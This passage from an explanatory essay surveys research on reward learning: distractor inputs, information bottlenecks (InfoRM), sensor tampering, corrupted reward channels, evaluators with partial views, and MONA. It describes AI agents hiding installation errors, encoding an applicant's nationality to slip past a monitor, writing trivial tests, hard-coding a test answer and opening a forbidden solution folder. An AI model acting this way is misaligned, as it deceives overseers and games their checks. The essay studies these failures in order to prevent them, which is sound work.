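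Hiding the food also gave the distractors more influence. The comparisons still depended on the food, so the fitting process had to account for them with the remaining inputs. The reward model put extra weight on part of the distance between the spoon and the mouth, and it also gave weight to one of the joint angles and two components of the action, none of which should have counted in that way. A designer who finds a strange weight in a reward model may therefore need to add an input, because deleting the one with the strange weight could just move that weight to another input.

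### Inputs in the wrong form

Removing the distractors did not help in Feeding because the reward needed the input that caused most of the trouble. The model received the spoon's position relative to the mouth as signed coordinates. Suppose −30 means the spoon is 30 cm in front of the mouth, 0 means it is at the mouth, and 20 means it is 20 cm behind the mouth. The true reward falls as the distance from the mouth grows, so it ranks these positions −30, 20 and 0 from worst to best. A reward that rises with the coordinate ranks 20, which is behind the head, above 0.

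Almost all the training runs approached the mouth from the front, where the two rewards agree. The reward model learned the simpler rule, and the policy moved the spoon towards the person's head and even past it. Giving the model the unsigned distance would rule out this mistake, and adding a few runs in which the spoon goes behind the head and the person objects might too. But the designer has to think of one of these fixes, and sorting the inputs into relevant and irrelevant ones doesn't lead to either.

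Itch Scratching failed for a different reason. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, lands far enough from the previous point of contact and presses no harder than a set limit. The reward model received the positions and forces from the current and previous steps, which Tien and colleagues say was all the information it needed. They tried more data, larger networks, error-free comparisons and removing the distractor inputs, but the arm still didn't learn to scratch. Performance improved drastically when they added one input, "scratched", which records whether the arm has just made a proper scratch.

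The reward model could have computed the scratch input from its other inputs. Providing it helped because the network no longer had to learn a rule that combines several variables, each of which matters only when the others have the right values. Such a rule is harder to learn than a constant weight on something like a joint movement that happens to accompany good runs. The drawback is that a person has to define a scratch precisely, and that definition is a large part of the reward the model was supposed to learn. On a real robot, someone would also have to build a scratch detector.

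Performance improved when the designers removed eight inputs from one task and when they added a redundant input to another, so counting inputs is a bad way to judge a reward model. The experiments used small networks on only three tasks, which is too little to show how often this happens elsewhere.

### Cutting 97 inputs to 36

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, looked for a workable list of inputs on a real robot arm. In their example, the arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop and a person pushes the arm away. The robot first checks whether the features it already has, such as height above the table, can explain the push. If they can't, it asks the person to teach it the missing feature. The person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance seems safe.

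Bobu and colleagues call this path a feature trace. The feature, here closeness to the laptop, should decrease along the whole trace, so every state ranks above every later one. An average trace had 39 states, which gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 comparisons. A small network learns the feature from these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to single states instead of whole runs. The robot then adds the new feature to its reward and uses the original push to set that feature's weight.

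The network could have received as many as 97 numbers:

| Information | Numbers available | Numbers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | 7 | 0 |
| Positions of the joints | 21 | 21 |
| Positions of objects | 6 | 6 |
| Rotations of the joints | 63 | 9 (the hand only) |
| Total | 97 | 36 |

Most of these numbers are redundant. Anyone who knows the 7 joint angles can calculate the position and rotation of every joint, so those angles and the 6 object coordinates describe the whole scene in 13 numbers. With only these 13, the network would have had to learn the arm's geometry from a handful of traces, and Bobu and colleagues found that adding the calculated positions and rotations made the learned features significantly better. But with all 97 numbers, the network frequently picked up accidental correlations. The list of 36 was a compromise between the shortest list and the full one.

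Even 36 inputs caused trouble for some features. When a person moves the arm away from a laptop, the hand also tends to turn, and a few traces aren't enough for the network to learn whether position or rotation matters. The errors grew noticeably for two of the six features that Bobu and colleagues tested: keeping away from a person, and avoiding a laptop that had moved since training. The network learned all six features more accurately when it received only the positions or only the rotation, whichever the feature depended on.

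They therefore automated the choice. The program trains one network on the positions and another on the rotation, using half of the traces, and checks how well each predicts the order of states in the other half. It keeps the group of inputs that predicts better and trains a final network on that group with all the traces. This picked the right group in about 85% of experiments. Automating the choice solved the problem with the two difficult features but made the results more variable, because a wrong choice leaves the network without the information it needs. Bobu and colleagues suggest asking the person which group matters, which is a much easier question than what the reward function should be.

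A person who knows more about the feature can cut the list of inputs further. One feature discouraged the arm from hitting either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, from passing between them. With 27 position inputs, the network learned roughly where the objects were but missed the finer pattern. It reproduced the pattern well when given only the nine inputs for the positions of the hand and the two objects.

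The full method also beat a network that learned its reward from complete demonstrations, on three tasks and at every amount of data tested. Some of this advantage comes from the traces, which isolate one feature at a time, so shorter lists don't account for all of it. In a later test, 12 people taught features to a simulated arm, and their results were much closer to an expert's than to chance. All 12 had a technical background, and the experimenters told them which feature to teach, whereas somebody who is vaguely uncomfortable with how a robot moves may not know what to demonstrate.

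### Limiting the amount of information

Nobody can write a list like this when the input is an image or a page of text, because no single pixel or word is a distractor in itself. An information bottleneck limits the total amount of information that reaches the score and leaves training to find out which information is worth keeping. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the input X into a noisy summary Z, and the rest of the network receives only Z. The designer sets a limit I_c:

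I(X; Z) ≤ I_c

I(X; Z) is the mutual information between the input and the summary, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose half of the vacuum cleaner's runs leave a clean floor. A summary that records only whether the floor is clean carries 1 bit. If it also records which of eight equally likely hours the run started in, and the hour is unrelated to the dirt, it carries 3 more bits. With a limit of 1 bit, the network must leave out the hour to fully record whether the floor is clean.

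Mutual information is hard to calculate for images, so engineers limit a quantity that is never smaller. For each input, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for every number in the summary, and then draws the number at random from that range. The cost of one such number, in units of about 1.44 bits, is

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A mean of 0 and a spread of 1 incur no penalty, because the summary is pure noise whatever the input was. A mean of 2 with a spread of 0.1 incurs a penalty of 3.8 nats, or about 5.5 bits. This precision is worthwhile only for things that improve the network's predictions enough to offset the penalty.

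*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to imitation. It builds on GAIL, in which the agent earns reward when the discriminator mistakes its movements for the expert's. A discriminator with access to everything can often find some tiny difference that separates the two perfectly. Everything the agent tries then scores about equally badly, so the reward is no guide to how to improve. Perfect separation takes 1 bit, and the paper set the limit at 0.5. During training, an automatic rule raises the penalty on information when the amount getting through is above the limit and lowers it when the amount is below.

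A simulated human figure was trained to copy motion-capture recordings, one for each skill. The table gives the average error in joint angles, in radians, so lower is better.

| Skill | GAIL without a limit | With the bottleneck | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Cartwheel | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Dance | 1.31 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Run | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
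| Spinning kick | 1.07 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck cut the error by more than half on four skills, though the hand-written reward was still better on all four. Adding noise to the discriminator's inputs worked nearly as well for the backflip, with an error of 0.42, but left the cartwheel's error at 0.92. Peng and colleagues think a network can learn to make fixed noise negligible, and that limiting information prevents this. The difference was clearest when the figure had to learn to run from a video, which only the version with the bottleneck managed. Each frame contained 12,288 numbers (64 × 64 pixels in three colours).

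They also added the bottleneck to Fu and colleagues' method. They inferred a reward from demonstrations in one maze and used it to train a new policy in the maze's mirror image. In the harder of two mazes, a policy trained on the original method's reward scored −0.2 on average, compared with 74.0 with the bottleneck and 153.2 for the expert.

The bottleneck itself may account for little of this improvement. The score was already 62.3 with the noisy encoder but no limit on information. Scores varied by more than 30 points between the five runs of each version, so the remaining gain of about 12 could be due to chance. The best result, 156.5, came from combining the bottleneck with a gradient penalty, which stops the discriminator's output from changing too sharply as its input changes. In the easier maze, the gradient penalty alone did as well as the combination.

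A bottleneck also can't distinguish causes from coincidences. It drops the starting hour when the hour doesn't help predict which run people prefer. If every clean run happened in the morning, a summary that records "morning" predicts the answers exactly as well as one that records "clean", and both use one bit. The bottleneck helps remove details that a large network would otherwise memorise, but it won't remove a strong and consistent coincidence in the data.

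### InfoRM

Developers also use reward models to train language models. People compare two responses to a prompt, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score responses, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to get higher scores. Response length is a well-known distractor. People often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be long, so a reward model can end up rewarding length by itself.

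Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, put a bottleneck into a reward model of this kind. Their objective, with Y standing for the answer people gave in a comparison, is to maximise

I(Z; Y) − β I(X; Z | Y)

The first term of the objective measures how much information the summary contains about people's preferences. The second measures how much it contains about the text beyond those preferences, and β sets how heavily this extra information is penalised. In practice, the program maximises the usual Bradley-Terry fit minus β times a penalty on the summary. The summary was at most 128 numbers long.

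Miao and colleagues first tested InfoRM in a simulation where a larger reward model supplied the preference labels in place of a human. They reversed 25% of those labels. When they trained a language model on an ordinary reward model, the ordinary model's score for the responses kept rising, but the larger model's score eventually fell. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising.

They then used real human comparisons to train a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, and had GPT-4 compare its responses with those of other chatbots. One of these used an ordinary reward model. Another added a KL penalty, which lowers the reward when the chatbot's word choices drift from those it would have made before reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the InfoRM chatbot won and lost. The remaining comparisons were ties.

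| Test prompts | Against an ordinary reward model | Against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help | 54.5% won, 12.0% lost | 49.0% won, 19.5% lost |
| Harmful or sensitive requests | 54.2% won, 13.3% lost | 44.3% won, 11.4% lost |
| General instructions (AlpacaFarm) | 45.1% won, 23.5% lost | 38.5% won, 26.3% lost |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 70.4% won, 11.6% lost | 68.6% won, 9.8% lost |

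The chatbot also gave much shorter responses than one trained on the ordinary reward model, which fits the claim that the bottleneck had removed some of the reward for length. On general instructions, it did about as well as a chatbot trained with WARM, a method that averages the weights of several reward models. It won 30.3% of the comparisons and lost 29.2%.

The reward models' accuracy on ordinary test data would not have predicted these wins. On comparisons like those in training, InfoRM scored 73.7% for helpfulness and the ordinary model 73.6%. InfoRM scored higher on unfamiliar data, with 66.6% against 65.4% on one test and 46.9% against 40.6% on another. Tien and colleagues found the same problem with test accuracy in their robots.

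### Where the bottleneck fell short

In a follow-up, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, repeated the comparison with four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. On requests for help, InfoRM again beat an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty by a wide margin. With Qwen2.5-7B, for example, it won 62.1% of comparisons and lost 14.7%. The harmful and sensitive requests gave a much less favourable picture:

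| Language model | InfoRM won | Tied | InfoRM lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 34.9% | 36.7% | 28.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.6% | 29.5% | 32.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 25.1% | 47.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7% | 32.5% | 37.8% |

InfoRM lost more often than it won with two of the four models, and it also lost with those two on a separate set of safety prompts. In these comparisons InfoRM had no KL penalty, so filtering the reward model's inputs was its only protection against reward hacking. The competing method used a KL penalty, which could limit the effects of a flawed reward by keeping the language model close to its starting point.

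The follow-up adds a limit of this second kind. Miao and colleagues noticed that when GPT-4 flagged a response as reward hacking, for example because it was repetitive or needlessly refused a request, its summary Z usually lay far from those of responses written before reinforcement learning. They therefore subtract a multiple of this distance from the reward:

distance = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

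Here μ is the average summary of the earlier responses and Σ describes how those summaries vary. The formula measures distance relative to normal variation, so a shift of 2 counts as 4 in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.5, but only as 1 where it is 2. With this penalty, InfoRM won by 33.9% to 27.1% on the harmful and sensitive requests, even with Qwen2.5-7B. It beat a version of InfoRM with an ordinary KL penalty by only 31.6% to 27.5% on those requests, but by 51.2% to 17.0% on requests for help.

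GPT-4 judged both the quality of the responses and which of them were hacking, so any flaw it tends to miss would affect both results. The 2024 paper reports that its win rates depend on the wording of the instructions to GPT-4. It also lists three candidate values for β and three for the length of the summary. The largest of each gave the best results, so values outside that range may work better. The models in both papers are much smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

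Other researchers target particular distractors. According to Miao and colleagues, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model with two outputs to separate the effect of length from the rest of the preference, and Liu and colleagues used a causal framework to make better use of the context in comparison data. Bobu and colleagues point to invariant risk minimisation, a method for finding a rule that works equally well in several sets of data. For the vacuum cleaner, this would mean adding comparisons from a house where the good runs happen in the evening. The weight on mornings would then help in one house and hurt in the other, while the weight on clean floors would work in both. To find the second house, someone must at least suspect that the time of day might matter.

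A bottleneck doesn't require such a suspicion, but it can also discard too much. The distance penalty depends on the same summary as the reward. If the encoder drops something that people care about, such as whether the sources in an answer exist, a language model can start inventing sources without changing its reward or its distance from normal responses.

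## When the reward sees only sensors or a human's partial view

An information bottleneck discards part of what a reward model receives, but in a real house, much of what matters never reaches the model. Its inputs come from sensors, or from a person who watches through them, and the agent's actions affect what the sensors detect.

### One image, many rooms

In *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, Turner (2019) imagines a reward function far better than any engineer could build. A wise and moral person studies each image from the agent's camera for as long as they like and rates how good it is, and that rating is the reward. Turner argues that even this may not produce good behaviour, because different states of the world can produce the same image. A black image could come from a good situation or a bad one, and an image of people dying could be real or a perfect fake.

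Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner's camera shows spotless floorboards and a rug. The room may be clean, or the robot may have pushed the rug over the dirt. If 90% of such images have come from clean rooms so far, a sensible householder might rate the image at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. A robot trained on this rating can earn 0.9 by moving the rug. If that is quicker than vacuuming, most of these images will soon come from dirty rooms. The 0.9 rating will then be too high, because it was based on how often such images came from clean rooms before training changed the robot's behavior.

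A designer therefore can't judge a reward on single observations by examining the reward alone. A commenter on Turner's post gives the example of an agent that should gather all the blue blocks in a room and earns reward for having blue in view. This reward might work well if the agent can only pick up and move blocks, but not if it also has a brush and blue paint. Turner concludes that alignment is a property of a reward function in a particular environment. The designer has to work out which sequences of observations the agent could bring about and make sure that the highest-scoring one is what people want.

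Turner limits the argument to agents that plan far ahead and can find the best policy. It doesn't apply if the agent observes the full state. In that case, if the world is deterministic and has finitely many states, some Markovian reward makes a desirable policy the only optimal one. This is compatible with the kitchen-and-hall task, which no Markovian reward could express, because that task required two plans to both be optimal and Turner needs only one. Basing the reward on the last k observations doesn't help much unless k is very large, though the problem probably eases if each observation contains a lot of information.

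Turner also exempts methods that score whole sequences of observations, as when people compare recorded runs, and thinks it quite possible that developers will use a method the concern doesn't apply to. Whole sequences contain more information, so a recording might show the robot pushing the rug. But it shows the dirt only if the camera recorded it before the rug covered it.

### Two routes from an action to a reward

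In the rug example, the camera works properly but records a misleading scene. Everitt and colleagues study agents that can also change how the scene appears to the sensor. In their grid, the agent and the reward function see only the same four squares, above and to the right of the agent. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view of the goal area. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a camera lens, and if it tries to add a fifth, they all disappear.

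The grid contains one real diamond, so an honest agent can never show more than one in the goal area. The agent earns the most by filling all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. An action can therefore affect the reward by two routes:

action → positions of the diamonds → observation → reward

action → condition of the sensor → observation → reward

When the reward function reads only an observation, an agent can increase its reward by changing what the sensor measures, as the designer wants, or by tampering with the sensor. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. If no chain of causes runs from the agent's actions through the sensor to the reward, the agent can't have an instrumental goal to tamper with the sensor. If there is such a chain, the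 goal is possible but not certain, because the sensor might be too hard to reach or changing it might not affect the reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim only that a standard reinforcement learning agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward inputs.

One definition counts a change as tampering when it takes the relationship between the sensor reading and the relevant facts outside the range the designer intended. An agent that turns its head also changes this relationship, but designers normally mean to allow that, so whether the vacuum cleaner that faces a wall is tampering depends on which views the designer meant to allow. The robot arm that flipped its brick was not tampering by this definition, because its reward function received an accurate height for the underside of the brick. The fault was in how the function turned that height into reward.

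An agent has less incentive to tamper with an observation when its policy and reward function share it, because the agent may need that observation to choose its next action. A robot vacuum that covers its only camera can't find the remaining dirt or its dock, but if its reward comes from a separate camera on the ceiling, it can block that camera and still find its way around. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the net incentive to tamper is stronger when the observations are separate.

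This complicates the case for giving the reward function extra inputs. In the feeding experiment, the reward model needed information about the food, but the policy did not. On a real robot, a separate sensor could supply that information, but the policy would work just as well if the sensor failed. The designer can put the sensor out of the robot's reach, which makes tampering harder but doesn't change the incentive to tamper. Having the policy and the reward function share a sensor is also only a partial protection, because the robot that faces the wall can collect the highest possible reward without moving again and so no longer needs its camera.

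### Rewarding what the agent believes

A reward based on the agent's whole history can avoid input tampering in principle, but somebody has to find a usable one. Everitt and colleagues analyse a more compact alternative, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012. It suits agents with a predictive model, a program that forecasts future observations. Such a model usually maintains a belief state, which summarises the relevant parts of the history. In the grid, the belief state could be a probability for each possible position of the diamond. Hibbard's method calculates the reward from the belief state and uses the observations only to keep the beliefs accurate.

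If the agent tapes a fake diamond to its lens, its history includes the taping. An accurate model will then assign a low probability to a real diamond being there, so the fake adds little or no reward.

The reward function has to interpret the belief state, though, and what the numbers in a belief state mean depends on the model. One model might represent 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). If further training switches the model from the first encoding to the second, the same reward function will encourage the opposite behaviour. A large neural network's belief state would contain many more numbers, none of them labelled. If the reward function wrongly counts some belief states as success, the agent can earn reward by getting into those states.

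The agent might also gain by changing its own predictive model. Everitt and colleagues show how to remove this incentive by requiring that the agent plan as though it will always use its current model, that its reward function stay fixed, and that the model affect the world only through the agent's actions. The relationship between states and beliefs then remains stable enough for someone to interpret the beliefs in principle, but Everitt and colleagues leave open how to do so in practice.

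The method also fails if the observations never show whether the agent has done the task. To predict observations, a model needs to track the real diamond only if the diamond's position could affect a later observation. In the grid it can, because the agent can clear its lens and look again. If the tape were permanent and covered everything, the model could predict every image correctly without tracking the diamond.

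In the discussion under Turner's post, one commenter argues that a similar proposal divides the designer's problem into building an accurate model of the world and identifying good states within that model. A reply objects that the model's idea of a diamond would have to match ours very closely if an agent is to maximise it. The commenter accepts that the agent might, for instance, count only stones with the typical diamond shape, but still expects it to produce a very large amount of real diamond, provided that the separate problem of an agent pushing a slightly wrong target to extremes is solved.

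### Asking about one room from another

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues look for additional evidence that could expose a false reward. In their model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function may change it before the agent receives it. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward.

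The paper first proves that without limits on how rewards can be corrupted, no agent can do well in every case. Suppose a robot receives 1 point per step both for standing in the shower and for baking cakes. In one possible world, baking cakes is truly worth 1 and standing in the shower 0, and in another these values are reversed. The robot receives the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Over 100 steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 100, however it divides its time between the two activities. It therefore gets 50 or less in at least one world, while a robot that knew the true values would get 100.

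The general proof pairs each possible true reward r with its opposite, 1 − r, in the same way. A policy's regret is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy for that world. The proof shows that any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

An agent can perform badly even if only a few states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues construct cases with n suspect states in which an ordinary agent averages 1 − 1/n less reward per step than the best policy. With ten suspect states, that is a loss of 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. An agent that treats the reward only as evidence about the true reward, and reasons correctly from that evidence, can do just as badly. It observes each state's reward only while in that state, so it never gets evidence that contradicts an inflated reward.

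Decoupled feedback lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. Suppose the robot knows that its feedback is corrupt in at most one of two rooms. With ordinary feedback, if it receives 0 in the hall and 1 in the bathroom, the true values could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. With decoupled feedback, it can learn about both rooms from each of them. If it receives 0 for the hall and 1 for the bathroom in both places, these values must be correct, because otherwise the feedback would be corrupt in both rooms.

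Decoupling does not remove the impossibility result by itself, since every source could be wrong in the same way. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the true reward if at most q states are corrupt and it can get feedback about each state in one of two ways:

- from at least one state that the designers have made safe, or
- from more than 2q different states.

If q is 2, for example, five sources are enough, because at least three are correct and form a majority. The agent must also be able to travel between any two states. Under these conditions, its average regret per step eventually falls to zero.

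Ordinary reinforcement learning meets this condition only if there is no corruption. An agent that learns by watching a supervisor's actions mostly learns about states it could soon reach, so it may not see each state from enough viewpoints. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which such an agent settles permanently in a corrupt state. They are more optimistic about learning values from stories, which can describe almost any state from almost any other, and about occasional careful human evaluations in a safe place such as the lab.

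If the designer can't provide extra feedback, the agent can optimise less strictly. A quantilising agent chooses at random among the states with a high observed reward, so it will probably avoid the corrupt ones if they are rare. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the average regret is at most about 0.06. This bound assumes that high rewards are common and that the agent can stay in any state it chooses.

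The results for decoupled feedback rest on the assumption that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives the feedback. This fits a short-circuited sensor, but not a householder who can't tell a clean floor from a rug spread over dirt. The householder will make the same mistake in every room, and asking similar people won't help. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that systematic mistakes by a supervisor probably call for different assumptions.

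### People who see part of what happened

In one well-known case, people judged a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They watched it from a single angle, so the hand could look as though it was holding the ball when it was only between the ball and the camera. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) credits the example to a 2017 OpenAI post by Amodei, Christiano and Ray, though it is often associated with the paper by Christiano and colleagues that introduced this way of learning from human comparisons that same year. Even if the camera works and the people are careful, a reward model that fits such judgements correctly will give a high score to the appearance of a grasp.

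Lang and colleagues give a mathematical account of this failure. In their model, the policy observes the full state, while the evaluator receives only some observations, o. The evaluator's belief B(s | o) gives a probability to each run s that might have produced them. If G(s) is a run's true return, the evaluator values what they observed at

G_obs(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

and compares runs using these values in the Bradley-Terry formula. Standard training assumes that the evaluator saw everything. With unlimited comparisons, and if a given run always produces the same observations, it therefore learns G_obs and trains the policy to look as good as possible.

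The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which it looks better than it is, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation means that average overestimation and the apparent return are both higher.
- Overjustification means that average underestimation and the true return are both lower.

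Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who meets with an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan what to do next. Spending the full hour on last week's work tells the adviser more but is a worse use of the time. Deceptive inflation does not require the policy to intend to mislead.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur when training produces a policy that looks best but isn't, and the truly best policy doesn't look best. The proof follows from an identity for each policy's averages:

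apparent return − true return = overestimation − underestimation

The trained policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the truly best policy, so the left side is larger. The right side can be larger only if overestimation has increased or underestimation has decreased.

The result holds only if the evaluator doesn't know exactly which policy produced the run. An evaluator who knew the policy and reasoned perfectly could calculate its expected return without observing anything, and the apparent and true returns would be equal. In the rug example, the householder's 90% was wrong because it described the robot before training.

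### An installation log

In one example from Lang and colleagues, an AI assistant installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. Installing a graphics driver earns 1 point. The assistant can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics cards. Success earns 10 more points, and a failure that appears in the log loses 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages during the installation, and a failure hidden this way loses 6.

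If only the driver appears in the log, the evaluator doesn't know whether the assistant stopped there, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of −5. An evaluator who considers the two equally likely values this log at −2. The table gives the expected returns in two settings that Lang and colleagues tested. Suspicion is the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when reading this log.

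| After installing the driver | True return (50% chance of success) | Apparent return (50% suspicion) | True return (10% chance of success) | Apparent return (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA with errors in the log | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first setting, the best choice is to try the installation openly, but hiding errors looks better, which is a case of deceptive inflation. When errors are hidden, the installation succeeds half the time, for a total of 11, and leaves the ambiguous log the other half, so the apparent return is 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 2 = 4.5. Open installation would look best if the evaluator's suspicion were above 5/6, or about 83%.

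More suspicion causes a different problem in the second setting. The installation will probably fail, so the assistant should stop after the driver. But a suspicious evaluator takes the short log as a sign of a hidden failure, and so rates the assistant higher if it openly attempts the installation. Doing so lowers the true return by 3.5 points compared with stopping. This is overjustification, and telling evaluators to be more sceptical would make it worse.

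### Correcting for the evaluator's view

If the designer knows exactly what the evaluator observes and believes, training can look for a return function that explains the comparisons given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that this determines the true return function up to a constant and any change that comes from rewards on single states and averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every possible set of observations.

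In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors. Suppose the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely. A reward of 10 for success in either case fits the evaluator's comparisons, but so do rewards of −90 for success without suppression and 110 for success with it, because the average is still 10. A policy trained on the second pair of rewards will suppress errors. More comparisons can't rule out that pair, even with a perfect model of the evaluator.

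Sometimes a partial view leaves no ambiguity about the value of each outcome. In another example, the assistant installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log records only errors from the NumPy installation, so a successful installation looks the same as stopping after Python. The value of stopping can be determined from other runs, which the evaluator can identify with certainty. Since the evaluator's score for the ambiguous log is an average of the values of the two outcomes, the value of a successful installation can then be calculated.

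Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four settings of these two examples with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for what the evaluator could see found it in three settings. The researchers attributed one of these successes, in the table's 10% setting, to luck, because the comparisons had left an ambiguity that could have led to a bad policy. In the 50% setting, the corrected training still produced a policy that hid errors.

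If there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But a designer would still have to learn roughly what those beliefs are, and they differ from person to person. People also don't assign probabilities to complete states of a complicated environment. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's expectations about a few features that matter to the reward. They also mention combining many cheap evaluations of partial observations with a few expensive ones where the person sees everything. For the robot hand, adding a second camera might have been simpler than modelling what people infer from the first.

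### Replacing outcomes with a forecast

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose leaving some information out of the reward. They designed the method to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where an agent follows an undesired plan and needs at least two of its steps to get the high return. For example, a robot could push a chair in front of the camera that supplies its reward and then collect points for a floor that looks clean. Pushing the chair earns nothing at the time, but the robot learns to do it because ordinary training gives an action credit for the rewards that follow.

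MONA trains each action only on the reward for that step, which has two parts:

r_MONA(s, a) = r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The first part, r_I, is the immediate reward. The second, r_A, is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. Suppose blocking the camera with the chair would earn the robot 20 points over the rest of the day. Under ordinary training without discounting, pushing the chair gets credit for all 20. Under MONA, those later points don't count toward the push, and a householder who has no reason to want the chair there gives 0 for it. If the householder gives 5 points for driving to the charger when the battery is low, the robot can still learn to prepare for later work.

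It is enough that the overseer doesn't expect moving the chair to do any good, even if they don't recognise it as a trick. But their estimate must not depend on what actually happens after the action, because later outcomes could then influence training again. Otherwise, the estimate can come from a hand-written rule, a model of human preferences or another AI system. It can even come from a prediction market or a research project, since training doesn't have to happen in real time.

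Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to control the current state and reward but no later ones, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to control them all. They compare MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments built to allow multi-step hacking.

| Environment | Multi-step hack | Intended behaviour | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests and then code | Write correct tests that are trivial to pass | Write varied tests that represent the problem well | Gemini 1.5 Flash, two steps |
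| Reviewing loan applications | Secretly encode the applicant's nationality so that a monitor misses it, then use it in the decision | Summarise the application and decide without nationality | Gemini 1.5 Flash, two steps |
| Moving blocks on a grid watched by a camera | Block the camera and then score twice | Score with one block | Simple planning program and small neural network, longer runs |

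Ordinary training produced the hack in all three environments, and MONA did not. In the first environment, the agent wrote tests and then wrote code that had to pass them. The tests earned reward for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem. The ordinary agent learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made them easy to pass. It earned a high reward but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent earned less reward but did much better on those tests. The comparison used ten training runs per method.

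More accurate forecasts from the overseer led to better policies, though noisy forecasts could also work well. When the approval depended on outcomes, multi-step hacking could return even though training still optimized only one step at a time. These results support the explanation of why MONA works, but they come from environments designed to allow a particular hack. The language model is now several generations old and had only two steps to plan over.

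MONA's drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't understand in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, and only later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer with the same first impression would have discouraged it. Go has a perfectly specified reward, so a surprising strategy that wins is good. With a flawed reward, a surprising strategy might score highly because it is good or because the reward is wrong, and people may not be able to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they considered the risks from those systems too limited to justify the loss of performance.

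MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. A chatbot that flatters a user in one answer gets its reward immediately, and so does the robot hand if people judge a whole grasp as one step. The agent can still gain by making an action look more promising to the overseer than it is, which is easier if it can explain the action first. Longer steps give the agent more room to find its own solutions, but the overseer then has to judge more at once and may miss a hack within a step.

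## What to show a grader of language-model outputs

In the MONA experiment with code, the grader ran only the tests the agent had written, so the agent could earn a high reward by making them trivial to pass. In training on code, mathematics and computer tasks, a developer can show the grader much more, including the final answer, a reference answer, test results, the final state of the files or database, a rubric (a list of criteria to check) and a log of everything the model did. Each of these inputs can correct a wrong verdict, but most can also cause one.

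### One bug and five attempts to fix it

Suppose an app reports how many minutes a robot vacuum ran each week, but it counts any run that continues past midnight twice, once for each day. Last week the robot ran for 60, 45, 30 and 90 minutes, and the 90-minute run went past midnight. The app shows a total of 315 minutes instead of 225.

A coding agent, which is a language model that can run commands and edit files, has to correct the function that adds up the minutes and report last week's total. It can see the app's code, a database of runs and one test, which checks that the function returns 225 for last week. The instructions forbid it to open a folder that contains the developers' own solution. Here are five things it might do:

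- Plain fix: it changes the function to count each run once.
- Renamed fix: it does the same, but gives a new helper function a different name from the one the developers chose.
- Special case: it leaves the bug in place and adds a line that returns 225 for last week.
- Clean-up: it fixes the bug but also deletes all runs older than a month, so that the test finishes sooner.
- Copy: it opens the forbidden folder and copies the solution.

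All five attempts report a total of 225. The table shows the grader's verdicts, with each column adding one input to those before it.

| Attempt | Answer and reference | Visible test | Hidden tests | Final database | Log of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
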